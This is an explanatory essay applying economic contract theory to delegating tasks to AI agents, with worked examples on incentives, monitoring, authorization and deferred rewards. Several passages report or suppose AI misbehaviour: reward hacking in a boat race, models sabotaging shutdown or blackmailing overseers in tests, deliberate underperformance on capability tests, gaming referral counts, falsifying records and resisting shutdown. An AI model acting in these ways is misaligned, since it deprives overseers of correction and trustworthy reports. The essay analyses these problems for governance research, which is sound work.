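# Principal-agent contracts for delegating work to increasingly capable AI: monitoring and renegotiation over time

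## Principals, agents and contracts

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose aims differ from the principal's and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. In the textbook cases the agent is human, such as an employee working for an employer, a driver covered by an insurer, or a manager running a firm for its shareholders. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how the principal can deal with this problem, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on it. A contract in this literature is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent receives or may do, depending on what the principal can observe. It need not be a legal document. Economists and computer scientists have recently begun to apply the theory to AI systems that carry out tasks for people and firms.

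The problem arises only when the agent has different aims from the principal and also has private information. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), a standard textbook, explains that if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that dictated every action, and if the agent shared the principal's aims, it would put its private information to good use. Car insurance meets both conditions. *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) points out that full cover would work if drivers took the same care whoever bore the loss, or if the insurer could see each careless act and refuse to pay for it. Neither is true, so insurers make drivers pay for part of the damage.

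Economists distinguish hidden action from hidden information. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the principal cannot see what the agent does, only results that depend partly on chance. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the agent knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not. A firm that asks an AI agent to fix a software bug faces hidden action if it cannot tell how thoroughly the agent tested the fix. It faces hidden information if it cannot tell whether the agent was able to find the underlying fault.

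Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, trace this gap to features of agents built on language models. Such an agent works from a limited window of text that its supervisor may never see. Its behaviour depends on numerical parameters that are very hard to interpret, and the reasoning it displays may be partial or composed after the fact. Their evidence for the other ingredient, conflicting aims, comes largely from simulated settings in which a model faced something like a threat of replacement, and it is hard to say how often ordinary use produces anything similar. However, the theory requires only a small difference between what the agent's behaviour tends towards and what the principal wants.

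### A worked example

A principal wants to delegate a task that is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent makes an effort, which costs the agent 10, and with probability 0.5 if the agent coasts, which costs nothing. Events follow the usual order in this literature: the principal offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses, the agent chooses whether to make the effort, the task succeeds or fails, and the principal pays according to the outcome. "Effort" here means anything that improves the result but that the agent would rather avoid, which for a company that supplies an AI system might be extra computation.

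Suppose first that the principal can see the agent's effort. The principal offers to pay 10 if the agent makes the effort. The agent is no worse off than if it had refused, and the principal keeps 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. This is the *first best*, the largest joint gain the two can achieve when nothing is hidden. Without effort, the joint gain is 50.

Now hide the effort. A flat fee of 10 stops working, since the agent collects it either way and saves itself the cost by coasting. The principal has to pay more after a success than after a failure. Let *s* be the payment after success and *f* the payment after failure. The agent makes the effort only if

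0.9*s* + 0.1*f* − 10 ≥ 0.5*s* + 0.5*f*,

which simplifies to *s* − *f* ≥ 25. Economists call this the *incentive constraint*. The *participation constraint* requires that the agent expect at least as much from the contract as from refusing it, which here means at least zero: 0.9*s* + 0.1*f* − 10 ≥ 0. Finally, the agent has no money to lose, so neither payment can be negative. That is *limited liability*.

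The lowest payments that meet all these conditions are *f* = 0 and *s* = 25. The agent makes the effort and expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 in pay, or 12.5 after its cost of 10. The principal expects to keep 90 − 22.5 = 67.5. This is more than the 50 it would expect if it paid nothing and the agent did not make the effort, but less than the first-best 80.

The missing 12.5 is the *agency rent*, which is what the agent receives beyond the least it would accept, because the principal cannot observe everything. An agent that coasts under this contract still succeeds half the time and then collects 25, so it expects 12.5 for no effort. The principal must leave a hard-working agent at least as well off. Laffont and Martimort derive general formulas for a cost of effort *c* and success probabilities *p*₁ with effort and *p*₀ without. The success payment is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) and the rent is *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁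 − *p*₀). The rent is therefore largest when an agent that coasts succeeds almost as often as one that works hard. If coasting succeeded only one time in ten, the success payment would drop to 12.5 and the rent to 1.25.

The rent is a transfer, and in this example it wastes nothing because 67.5 and 12.5 add up to the full 80. Waste appears when the stakes are smaller. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so on a task worth 40 it adds 16 in expected value at a cost of 10, a joint gain of 6. But the principal would have to pay 22.5 to get that effort, so the principal accepts low effort. With these probabilities, effort benefits the parties jointly on any task worth more than 25, but the principal will pay for it only on tasks worth more than 56.25, so tasks in between get too little effort.

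### Selling the project to the agent

The principal can remove the problem by selling the project to the agent for 80 and letting the agent keep whatever it yields. If the agent makes the effort, it expects 90 − 10 − 80 = 0, which is just enough for it to accept. If it coasts, it expects 50 − 80 = −30. So it makes the effort, and the principal gets 80 regardless of the outcome.

An agent that buys the project for 80 and does everything right still has a one in ten chance of getting nothing back, and an agent without assets cannot pay the 80. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, regard the sale as a trivial but unrealistic solution, because the principal usually has more money and is therefore better able to carry the risk. Assuming limited liability rules the sale out. The principal could also bring the agent's rent down to zero without a full sale,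 by setting a bonus of 12.5 for success and a fine of 12.5 for failure. If the agent can pay only part of the fine, each unit it can pay reduces the rent by one unit.

| Contract | Agent receives after success | Agent receives after failure | Effort? | Agent's expected gain | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 50 |
| Flat fee | 10 | 10 | No | 10 | 40 |
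| Success payment | 25 | 0 | Yes | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Bonus and fine | 12.5 | −12.5 | Yes | 0 | 80 |
| Sale for 80 | 20 | −80 | Yes | 0 | 80 |

A risk-averse agent wants extra pay for carrying risk, so the principal loses something even when liability is unlimited and the agent can afford the fine. Much of the classical work on employees explains the principal's loss this way. It is less obvious what risk aversion would mean for a language model, which is one reason the example uses limited liability instead.

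The example also relies on *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself now to an action one will later prefer not to take. Once the task has succeeded, the principal has what it wanted and would rather keep the 25. An agent that foresees this will not work hard. Laffont and Martimort avoid this problem by assuming a court that enforces whatever the parties agreed, which works only for terms the court can check. Much of the theory of long relationships concerns what happens when the principal cannot bind itself, or when both parties would later like to change the terms.

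With two possible outcomes, the best contract amounts to a share of the proceeds, in this case a quarter (25 out of 100). For richer tasks the best contract can be more complicated, and the principal can find it by solving one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each action it might want to induce. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, warn that this contract can pay the agent less for a better outcome and is sensitive to small changes in the assumed probabilities and costs. A fixed share is simpler but can earn the principal less. In their running example, with three actions and three outcomes, it earns 3 and the best contract earns 3.5. But they also report a 2015 theorem of Carroll's that a fixed share gives the best worst-case guarantee when the principal knows only some of the actions open to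 the agent. It is fairly normal for someone delegating to an AI agent not to know all of those actions, though this would be unusual for a foreman watching a farmhand.

### Three relationships that share one name

People speak of contracts with an AI in at least three settings, and the agent is a different party in each.

When a customer buys the use of an AI system, the agent is the company that supplies it, and the payment is money. Dütting and colleagues observe that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or per token (a fragment of text). Neither price depends on whether the task succeeds, so in the terms of the example, *s* − *f* is zero and the incentive constraint fails. They suggest paying by results instead: a brand could pay for a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement. The classical theory needs little adjustment here, because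 the supplier can refuse the deal and a court can enforce it. A large company can also afford a fine, so the parties can negotiate whether it bears losses from failure. Under a flat price, the supplier presumably stays careful because the customer can leave, which makes the value of future business part of the supplier's pay.

When a developer trains a model, the model is the agent and the reward acts as payment. The reward is a number that the training procedure computes from the model's output and uses to adjust its parameters, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The model does not spend or save this number. The incentive constraint carries over fairly well, since training will favour careful work only if it scores better on average than coasting. The other two constraints have no obvious counterpart, because a model cannot decline to be trained and a reward of −80 costs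 the developer no more to issue than one of +25. On the arithmetic above, the developer therefore owes no rent. The difficulty is that the score may leave out things the developer cares about. Such a reward resembles an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every circumstance that matters.

The remaining relationship begins after training, when a firm or a person puts the model to work. The agent is the deployed model, which receives no money, and the principal controls its access. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, lists tools, external systems, communication channels, computing resources, transactions and deployment itself as things the principal can grant or withhold. Making wider access in future depend on current conduct serves the same purpose as payment, provided that the model's behaviour responds to the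 prospect. Tian's mathematics assigns the agent a payoff, which Tian says may represent tendencies that training produced or merely summarise a consistent pattern of choices. Both interpretations require the model to behave with some consistency over time, but not to want anything in the human sense. Only experiments can establish whether a given model has that consistency.

Tian draws a distinction that wage contracts seldom need, between *execution capability*, the set of actions an agent is able to take, and *authorization*, the set that the principal permits. The agent can choose only among actions that are in both sets. One agent may know how to delete a company's database but have only a password for reading it, while another may have full access but lack the skill to use it. The principal sets the authorization and so knows what it is, at least on paper. It has to infer the agent's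 capability, which the agent can understate more easily than overstate, because it can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its ability.

An agent's capabilities and permissions also change at different times. If a supplier replaces a model with a stronger one and the customer leaves the permissions alone, the same permission to run programs on a server now covers things the old model could not have done. The agent's freedom has grown without anyone deciding to extend it. Tian also assumes that the principal can enforce its restrictions by technical means. If an agent can get around a restriction, that restriction is only an instruction, and the principal must again rely on incentives.

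### How quickly the tasks have grown

AI agents' abilities have changed so fast that contract terms which suited a system last year may not suit its successor. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this change with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. At the 50% horizon, the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates these horizons from over a hundred software tasks, and they do not measure how long an agent runs.

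*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised METR's earlier estimates using a larger set of long tasks. It put the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The faster rate compounds to roughly seventeenfold growth in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the slower one. In March, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, a small change relative to the trend.

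A 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether delegating tasks of that length is wise. A principal that delegates such a task should expect failure half the time even when the agent does its best, so it can infer little about the agent's effort from one failure.

The latest measurements are also the least certain. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is only a lower bound.

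## Why instructions to an AI are an incomplete contract

The principal in the worked example knows what success is and can recognise it, but people who delegate to AI systems often know only partly what success is. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This instruction is an incomplete contract because it leaves the agent to work out which platform it may use, what it may sell, which customers it may approach and how it may advertise.

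The rewards that developers use in training have similar gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that some gaps will nearly always remain, for much the same reasons that contracts between people have them.

### From contracts to rewards

The argument begins with reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function that assigns a value to each action in each situation. The function may match what people want only in the situations the designer considered. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling around targets that gave points, without finishing the race.

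For a human agent, the ideal remedy would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The agent would then do best for itself by doing what the principal wants. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write such a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

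The step from contracts to rewards rests on six pairs of reasons, listed here with an illustration of each.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Illustration | Why rewards are misspecified | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything | The sale of peas has no clause on hurricanes | The designer cannot think of everything | Points for hitting targets in a boat race |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | A landlord and a tenant skip a clause on a very rare kind of damage | Engineering is costly | A team ignores road conditions that its cars will seldom meet |
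| A court could not verify the term | Whether a mechanic's diagnosis was honest | Nobody knows how to implement the reward | Driving in a way that helps traffic to flow |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | A supply contract leaves later prices open | The designer plans to revise the reward | A team adjusts the reward after seeing the system in use |
| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap | A court decides what "reasonable care" requires | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap | Outside reviewers rule on disputed outputs |
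| Someone gains by leaving a gap | A seller who knows of a defect avoids raising the subject | Someone gains by leaving a gap | A designer hides from a network whether its data are real or simulated, so that it learns what the two have in common |

The last pair is the weakest match, since designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the match may become closer as systems advance, because more advanced systems might withhold information to keep people from rewriting the reward. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the reward that works best despite its gaps, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

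This is an argument by analogy, and developers have an advantage over employers: they can change a reward without the model's consent, and usually more cheaply than an employer can renegotiate a contract. That helps them fix gaps that show up in testing, but it does little about a gap that nobody notices until the system has acted on it.

A second difference is that nobody can be sure what a system built on a large neural network is pursuing, even when its developers chose the reward. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make this point in *An Economy of AI Agents*, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly treat an AI system as pursuing its stated reward. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write security flaws into code that users had requested. The model then also suggested hiring an assassin to a user who had trouble with a spouse, which it had not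 done before the training. Contract law has no counterpart to this, because signing a contract does not change an employee's character the way training on a reward changes an AI system.

### Whether an AI has interests of its own

Contract theory deals with people who have their own interests, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it also applies to AI systems. They acknowledge that an AI system does not need money or dislike work, and that it shares its designer's goal in principle because the designer chooses that goal. But they argue that the system acts on the stated reward, which differs from what the designer values. Once training on such a reward has begun, each side can do better by its own measure through actions that leave the other worse off. The boat-racing system, for example, circled because circling scored more than racing.

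They call a system *weakly strategic* if its reward diverges from human values in this way, and they include ordinary systems already in use. A *strongly strategic* system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to protect its original goal. In 2018 they considered the implications for such systems speculative. Hadfield and Koh have since cited experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and one of Anthropic's Claude models tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Researchers set up these tests, so the results show that models can behave this way but are weak evidence of how often they do.

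The reply works well for a model in training, since the incentive constraint applies whether or not the agent finds effort unpleasant, but it is less convincing as a full account of what goes wrong after deployment. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar case. Incentives cannot fix a lack of competence. If the agent in the worked example succeeded half the time however hard it tried, a principal who offered 25 for success would pay 12.5 on average without making success any more likely.

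Hadfield and Koh add that developers might be able to prevent shirking by choosing reward functions that give the agent no incentive to do less work. The agent could still put its effort into the wrong tasks. A model in which an AI agent divides its effort among several tasks is therefore likely to be more useful than one in which it either works or shirks.

### Paying for the part one can measure

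Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built such a model to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage, even when their employer has good measures of output. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills the tests cover.

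In the model, the agent chooses a list of efforts *t*, one for each task, at a cost to itself of *C*(*t*). The principal receives a benefit *B*(*t*) but pays according to noisy signals, which may reflect some of the efforts poorly or not at all. The agent therefore chooses *t* to maximise its expected pay minus *C*(*t*), and *B* affects that choice only to the extent that the signals track it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume a risk-averse agent but note that the problem does not depend on this. If the principal cannot observe *B* well enough, it cannot sell the project to the agent, and even a risk-neutral agent will misallocate its effort across tasks.

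Suppose the task in the worked example is to fix a software bug. The fix is worth 100 to the firm if it passes the firm's tests. It may also damage another part of the program, which would cost the firm 150, and the damage is discovered too late for payment to depend on it. An agent that coasts changes little and so rarely breaks anything. One that concentrates on the tests makes wider changes and does more damage. The agent could also work on both passing the tests and avoiding damage, at twice the cost.

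| What the agent does | Chance of passing the tests | Chance of damage | Cost to the agent | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 35 |
| Works on the tests alone | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| Takes care over both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 55 |

If the principal pays nothing for passing the tests, the agent coasts and the principal expects 50 − 15 = 35. If it pays 25, as in the original example, the agent works on the tests and the principal expects 90 − 60 − 22.5 = 7.5. No payment for passing the tests will produce careful work, because taking care over both tasks brings the agent the same expected pay as working on the tests alone and costs it 10 more. A larger payment would therefore only leave the principal with less. The principal does best with no success payment, unless the damage costs less than about 58.

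This reverses the conclusion of the one-task example, even though the tests are the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for any other activity that competes with it for the agent's attention. The result holds only if the tasks compete and an agent without a bonus still does something useful, as the coasting agent does here.

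Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. A designer can fairly reliably reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for being considerate to other drivers. If the designer rewards fast arrival less strongly than they could, the less reliable reward for consideration may have more influence on the car.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe two ways to manage the problem without better measurement. One is to restrict what the agent may do. They observe that firms rely on rules most where they cannot assess performance, which is why a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. In the bug-fixing example, the firm might deny the agent access to most of the program. If that cut the chance of damage to 0.15 when the agent works on the tests, the principal would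 expect 90 − 22.5 − 22.5 = 45 with the success payment, and the payment would be worthwhile again. The other way is to divide the work, giving one agent the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest. This is easier with AI agents than with employees, since the firm can run a second copy of a model to look for damage, though that copy may miss the same things as the first.

### Who decides in the gaps

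No contract covers every decision, so someone must have the right to make the remaining ones. Economists call this right *residual control*, and it usually belongs to whoever owns the asset in question. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore on who the owner should be. Some early decisions affect the parties' joint profit but cannot be specified in a contract. Joint profit is highest when the party whose decisions of this kind matter more owns the asset. If that party is the agent, the principal may do best to sell the firm to the agent.

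Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret ownership, for an AI system, as a kind of reward. An owner has reason to care about everything that affects the firm's value. A system that tags photographs on a social network would be more like an owner if its reward also reflected advertising revenue, the size of the network and bad publicity. They recall that Google's algorithms once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably harmed the company on each of these measures. A broader reward might have discouraged that mistake. But revenue and publicity are also only proxies for what people value, and by the multitask result, rewarding them could draw effort away from whatever they leave out. The sale for 80 in the worked example succeeded because the buyer received everything the project yielded. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the equivalent for a robot would be to give it the true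 human utility function, which designers cannot write down.

*Formal authority*, the right to decide, is also different from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) find that real authority depends on who has information, and that subordinates have more real authority when, for example, their superior is overloaded or decisions are urgent. An engineer who supervises fifty AI agents may have formal authority over every change they make but approve most of those changes without reading them. Agents can gain real authority in this way as they take on more and longer tasks.

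Aghion and Tirole's model implies that if the engineer learns more about each change, the agent may have less reason to investigate. Suppose an agent loses 10 by investigating a problem and gains 15 if the principal adopts the plan it then recommends. If the principal knows nothing about the problem and approves whatever the agent recommends, the agent nets 5 by investigating. Now suppose the principal is well informed half the time and then imposes a different plan. The agent's expected gain falls to 7.5, which is less than 10, so it stops investigating. The principal then gets no advice in the half of cases where it knows nothing. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, the principal might do better to stay uninformed, because this makes its promise not to interfere credible.

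The effect disappears if principal and agent would choose the same plan, and it is weaker where the principal can observe the investigation and reward it directly, as a developer often can during training. Where neither condition holds, a firm has to weigh the quality of the agent's work against the firm's ability to intervene, because the same information affects both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask, but do not answer, whether people could have information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores.

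They also propose that an agent's willingness to ask for human decisions could indicate how well aligned it is. A badly aligned agent loses more than a well-aligned one when a person's choice replaces its own, so in principle it will ask less often. But an agent could exploit a simple count of questions by asking only where it expected agreement or had little to lose, so any useful test would also have to consider which decisions it referred to a person.

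### How law and custom fill the gaps

Incomplete contracts between people mostly work, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the reason is the most important lesson for AI. In an example they borrow from earlier research on AI accidents, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. After training, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

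A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. If she broke it, the employer might charge her or dismiss her, other employers might hear of it, and she might feel guilty or incompetent. These consequences amount to an *implied term*, an obligation that law or custom adds to what the parties wrote down. Both parties can roughly predict how courts and the people around them will fill gaps in the contract. This also protects the worker, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out.

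A designer might respond by adding a penalty for breaking vases, or for disturbing the surroundings in general. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the boxes may contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so that nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will make their recovery harder. Specifying the right action for every such case would be another attempt to write a complete contract. They conclude that an AI system must be able to predict which actions a community would judge wrong in a given context, and must count those predictions against the actions. They compare this to the way children learn to feel shame or guilt when they break a rule, even if nobody punishes them.

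They offer this as a conjecture and present no system that does it. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they presumably start with far more knowledge of custom than the box-carrying robot. But a model may know a custom and still give it no weight. It is also unclear which community's judgement should count when people disagree. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh still treat it as an open question how to build agents that can fill gaps through shared norms as people do.

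The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, contains implied terms that fit delegation to an AI agent more closely. Kolt notes that human agents must interpret their instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. They also owe the principal loyalty, so the principal does not have to list every way in which they might exploit a gap. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more inclined to ask, though too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

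### Limits of the usual remedies

Kolt doubts that the tools that make human agents honour such duties will work well on AI agents. Pay and fines do not motivate a system that does not value money. Developers could perhaps make it value money, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Monitoring is difficult when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and a person may be a poor judge of a system meant to outperform people. Other AI systems can help monitor agents, but they may fail in similar ways. Enforcement is also difficult because prison and disgrace have no obvious effect on software, and a firm that relies on an agent for critical work may find it expensive to switch the agent off. An agent that valued its own freedom might respond to threats, but it would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

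These objections are stronger for a deployed model than for the company that supplies it, which cares about money and reputation and can correct the model's behaviour through training. They also apply more to deterrence than to prevention. A firm that withdraws an agent's access to its payment system stops further payments whether or not the agent cares about losing access. Kolt's point about competence also favours such restrictions, since they limit harm from mistakes as well as from conflicting aims.

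Hadfield and Koh consider the institutions that enforce agreements. Courts and credit agencies can hold people and firms to their agreements because people and firms have legal identities and records. AI agents currently lack the equivalent. One option is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is responsible for the agent's actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an instruction as broad as "make $1 million" makes an agent's behaviour hard to foresee. The alternative is to give AI agents legal personhood, as corporations have, so that others could sue them. An agent would then need assets in its own name for a court to seize. With those assets, the agent in the worked example could pay a fine, which limited liability had prevented. The fine would still influence the agent only if its behaviour responded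 to losing those assets.

Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and records of how agents have behaved. Records let future partners avoid agents that broke agreements, but a permanent record might exclude an agent because of an accident. Agents might also falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which participants can do this. In that model, cooperation always breaks down when participants stay for a very long time, but it can survive when they stay for a moderate time.

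Firms also rely on *relational contracts*, informal understandings that no court enforces and that people keep because they value the future of the relationship. These can adapt to events that nobody foresaw, so they complement an incomplete contract well. They usually depend on money to share the gains, but Hadfield and Koh observe that developers typically train AI agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and ask what form of record-keeping or money could serve this purpose for an artificial agent.

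## Future work as a reward

An agent keeps to a relational contract because of its *continuation value*, which is what it expects to gain from the rest of the relationship. The principal can pay less today if it makes this value depend on today's result.

### Two tasks instead of one

Suppose the principal in the worked example has two identical tasks, one after the other. Neither party discounts the future, so a gain on the second task counts as much as an equal gain on the first. If the principal treats the tasks separately, it pays 25 for each success and expects a total payoff of 2 × 67.5 = 135. The agent collects its rent of 12.5 twice.

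Now the principal announces that the agent will get the second task only if the first one succeeds. The second task still needs a success payment of 25, because by then the agent has no future work to lose, and so that task is worth 12.5 to the agent. Success on the first task therefore brings the agent a payment *s* and also this 12.5. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and costs 10, so the agent works if

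0.4 × (*s* + 12.5) ≥ 10,

which gives *s* ≥ 12.5. The first success payment falls by half. Over both tasks the agent expects 0.9 × (12.5 + 12.5) − 10 = 12.5, so the principal now pays one rent for two tasks.

The principal expects 0.9 × (100 − 12.5) = 78.75 from the first task. Its gain from the second task depends on what the principal can do when a hard-working agent fails, which happens one time in ten.

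| After a failure on the first task | First success payment | Principal's total | First agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent continues on the same terms | 25 | 135 | 25 |
| The principal dismisses the agent and has no replacement | 12.5 | 139.5 | 12.5 |
| The agent continues but gets no success payment | 12.5 | 144.5 | 12.5 |
| The principal dismisses the agent and replaces it for free | 12.5 | 146.25 | 12.5 |

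An agent kept on without a success payment will coast, but coasting still yields the principal 50, which is better than leaving the task undone. The agent gains nothing from this arrangement, so the threat of it deters the agent as much as the threat of dismissal. Both threats work because the agent would lose its rent. If the agent could pay fines and the principal used the bonus-and-fine contract, the second task would be worth nothing to the agent and neither threat would have any effect.

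The agent must also believe the threat of dismissal. If the principal has no replacement, the principal loses 67.5 from dismissal and the agent loses 12.5, so after a failure both would rather renegotiate and continue.

### One number in place of the whole history

Dismissing the agent after any failure becomes wasteful when there are more tasks. With four tasks and no replacement, the principal would expect 262.6, less than the 270 it would get without the threat of dismissal, because an agent that always works hard has only a 73% chance of reaching the fourth task. The principal would do better to forgive a failure by an agent with a good record. But after twenty tasks there are more than a million possible records of success and failure, and a contract could in principle treat each one differently.

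Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that one number can summarise the record in an endless relationship where both parties discount the future. The number is the agent's continuation value, meaning its expected utility from that point on, and it can be thought of as what the principal has promised the agent. Lambert's seminar slides on the paper, which share its title, give the solution as four functions of the promised value: the agent's effort, its pay for each level of output, the new promise for each level of output, and the principal's profit. If higher output is always better evidence of effort, both the pay and the new promise rise with output.

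One number is enough because the past matters to the agent only through what the agent can still expect. Sannikov (2008), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem*, explains that the principal could replace the rest of the contract with any other of the same value to the agent without changing the agent's earlier incentives. So after every history, the principal should choose the contract that delivers the promised value at the lowest cost.

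The worked example shows how this operates. Let *W* be the value promised to the agent before a task. The principal pays nothing for the moment and instead changes the promise to *U*₁ after a success or *U*₀ after a failure. The agent will work if *U*₁ − *U*₀ = 25, the same gap that the single success payment had to create. The principal keeps its promise if

0.9*U*₁ + 0.1*U*₀ − 10 = *W*.

Solving the two equations gives *U*₁ = *W* + 12.5 and *U*₀ = *W* − 12.5. The promise behaves like an account balance that the principal raises by 12.5 after a success and lowers by 12.5 after a failure. If the agent works hard, the balance rises by 10 per task on average, which covers the cost of its effort. The principal sets the initial balance at 12.5, dismisses the agent if the balance reaches zero, and otherwise pays out the balance after the last task.

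As before, an agent that fails the first task loses its place. One that succeeds has a balance of 25 and keeps its place even if it fails the second task. The following table gives the principal's expected total when it has no replacement agent.

| Number of tasks | No threat of dismissal | Dismissal after any failure | Running account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | 139.5 | 139.5 |
| 3 | 202.5 | 204.3 | 211.5 |
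| 4 | 270 | 262.6 | 282.8 |

The agent's total rent is 12.5 under either form of dismissal. The running account does better because it keeps good agents in work, which is possible only because the principal has postponed their pay. After a failure, the principal can withhold money it still owes. If it had paid each reward at once, the balance would have stayed low and dismissal would have been the only punishment left.

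### Deferred pay

Sannikov's model does the same thing in continuous time. Output *X* depends on the agent's effort *a* and on random noise, and the promised value *W* changes according to

d*W* = *r*(*W* − *u*(*c*) + *h*(*a*)) d*t* + *rY*(d*X* − *a* d*t*).

The first part tracks what the principal owes the agent, which grows at the interest rate *r*, falls by the utility *u*(*c*) the agent gets from its current pay, and rises by the cost *h*(*a*) of its effort. The second part creates the incentive by raising or lowering this amount when output differs from what the recommended effort should produce. The factor *Y* sets how large the adjustment is for a given difference. If the agent can only choose whether to work, *Y* must be at least *h*(*a*)/*a*, the cost of effort divided by the output it adds, which is 10/0.4 = 25 in the worked example.

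In Sannikov's model, the principal pays the agent nothing while the promised value is low, a range he calls the probationary interval. Paying nothing makes the promised value grow as fast as possible, which moves the agent away from the point where the relationship would end. Edward Lazear had argued in 1979 that firms can motivate young workers by letting wages rise over a career. Sannikov adds that later pay has to depend on results, because an agent who expects a raise regardless has no reason to work for it.

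Deferral has costs that the worked example leaves out. Sannikov's agent is risk-averse and prefers steadier pay. An impatient agent wants more in total if it has to wait. The principal must also be able to commit to paying later, since a principal that owes an agent 37.5 can save the money by finding a reason to dismiss it.

Sannikov points out that the one-number summary also fails if the agent has hidden savings, because two agents with the same promised value but different savings would respond differently to the same contract. An AI agent that secretly stored computing credits, or finished work early and held it back, would probably cause a similar problem.

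### When the relationship should end

In Sannikov's basic model, the agent stops working for good when the promised value reaches a low point or a high point. The low point is zero. The agent can always get at least zero by making no effort, so the principal can deliver exactly zero only by never paying again, which leaves no way to motivate the agent. At the high point, the agent is so well off that motivating further effort would cost too much, so the principal retires it on a constant income. Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, re-examine this retirement in a version where the two parties may discount the future at different rates. Retirement at the high point has little obvious relevance to AI because it depends on money losing its appeal as the agent grows richer. Sannikov notes that without this effect the high point may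 disappear.

The low point is higher for an agent with a good alternative elsewhere, because it will quit before its promised value reaches zero. The principal therefore defers more of the agent's pay, so that its promised value climbs away from the point where it would leave. The principal also defers more pay if it can promote the agent, because the agent will accept less now for the prospect of a better position. In Sannikov's version of promotion, the principal pays to train the agent, which makes its effort more productive. The principal delays the promotion because of the training cost and because training also improves the agent's offers from other firms.

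For a deployed AI model, the closest equivalent to promotion is wider authorization. This need not involve any training cost, so the reason to delay it is instead that the principal could lose more if the model misuses it.

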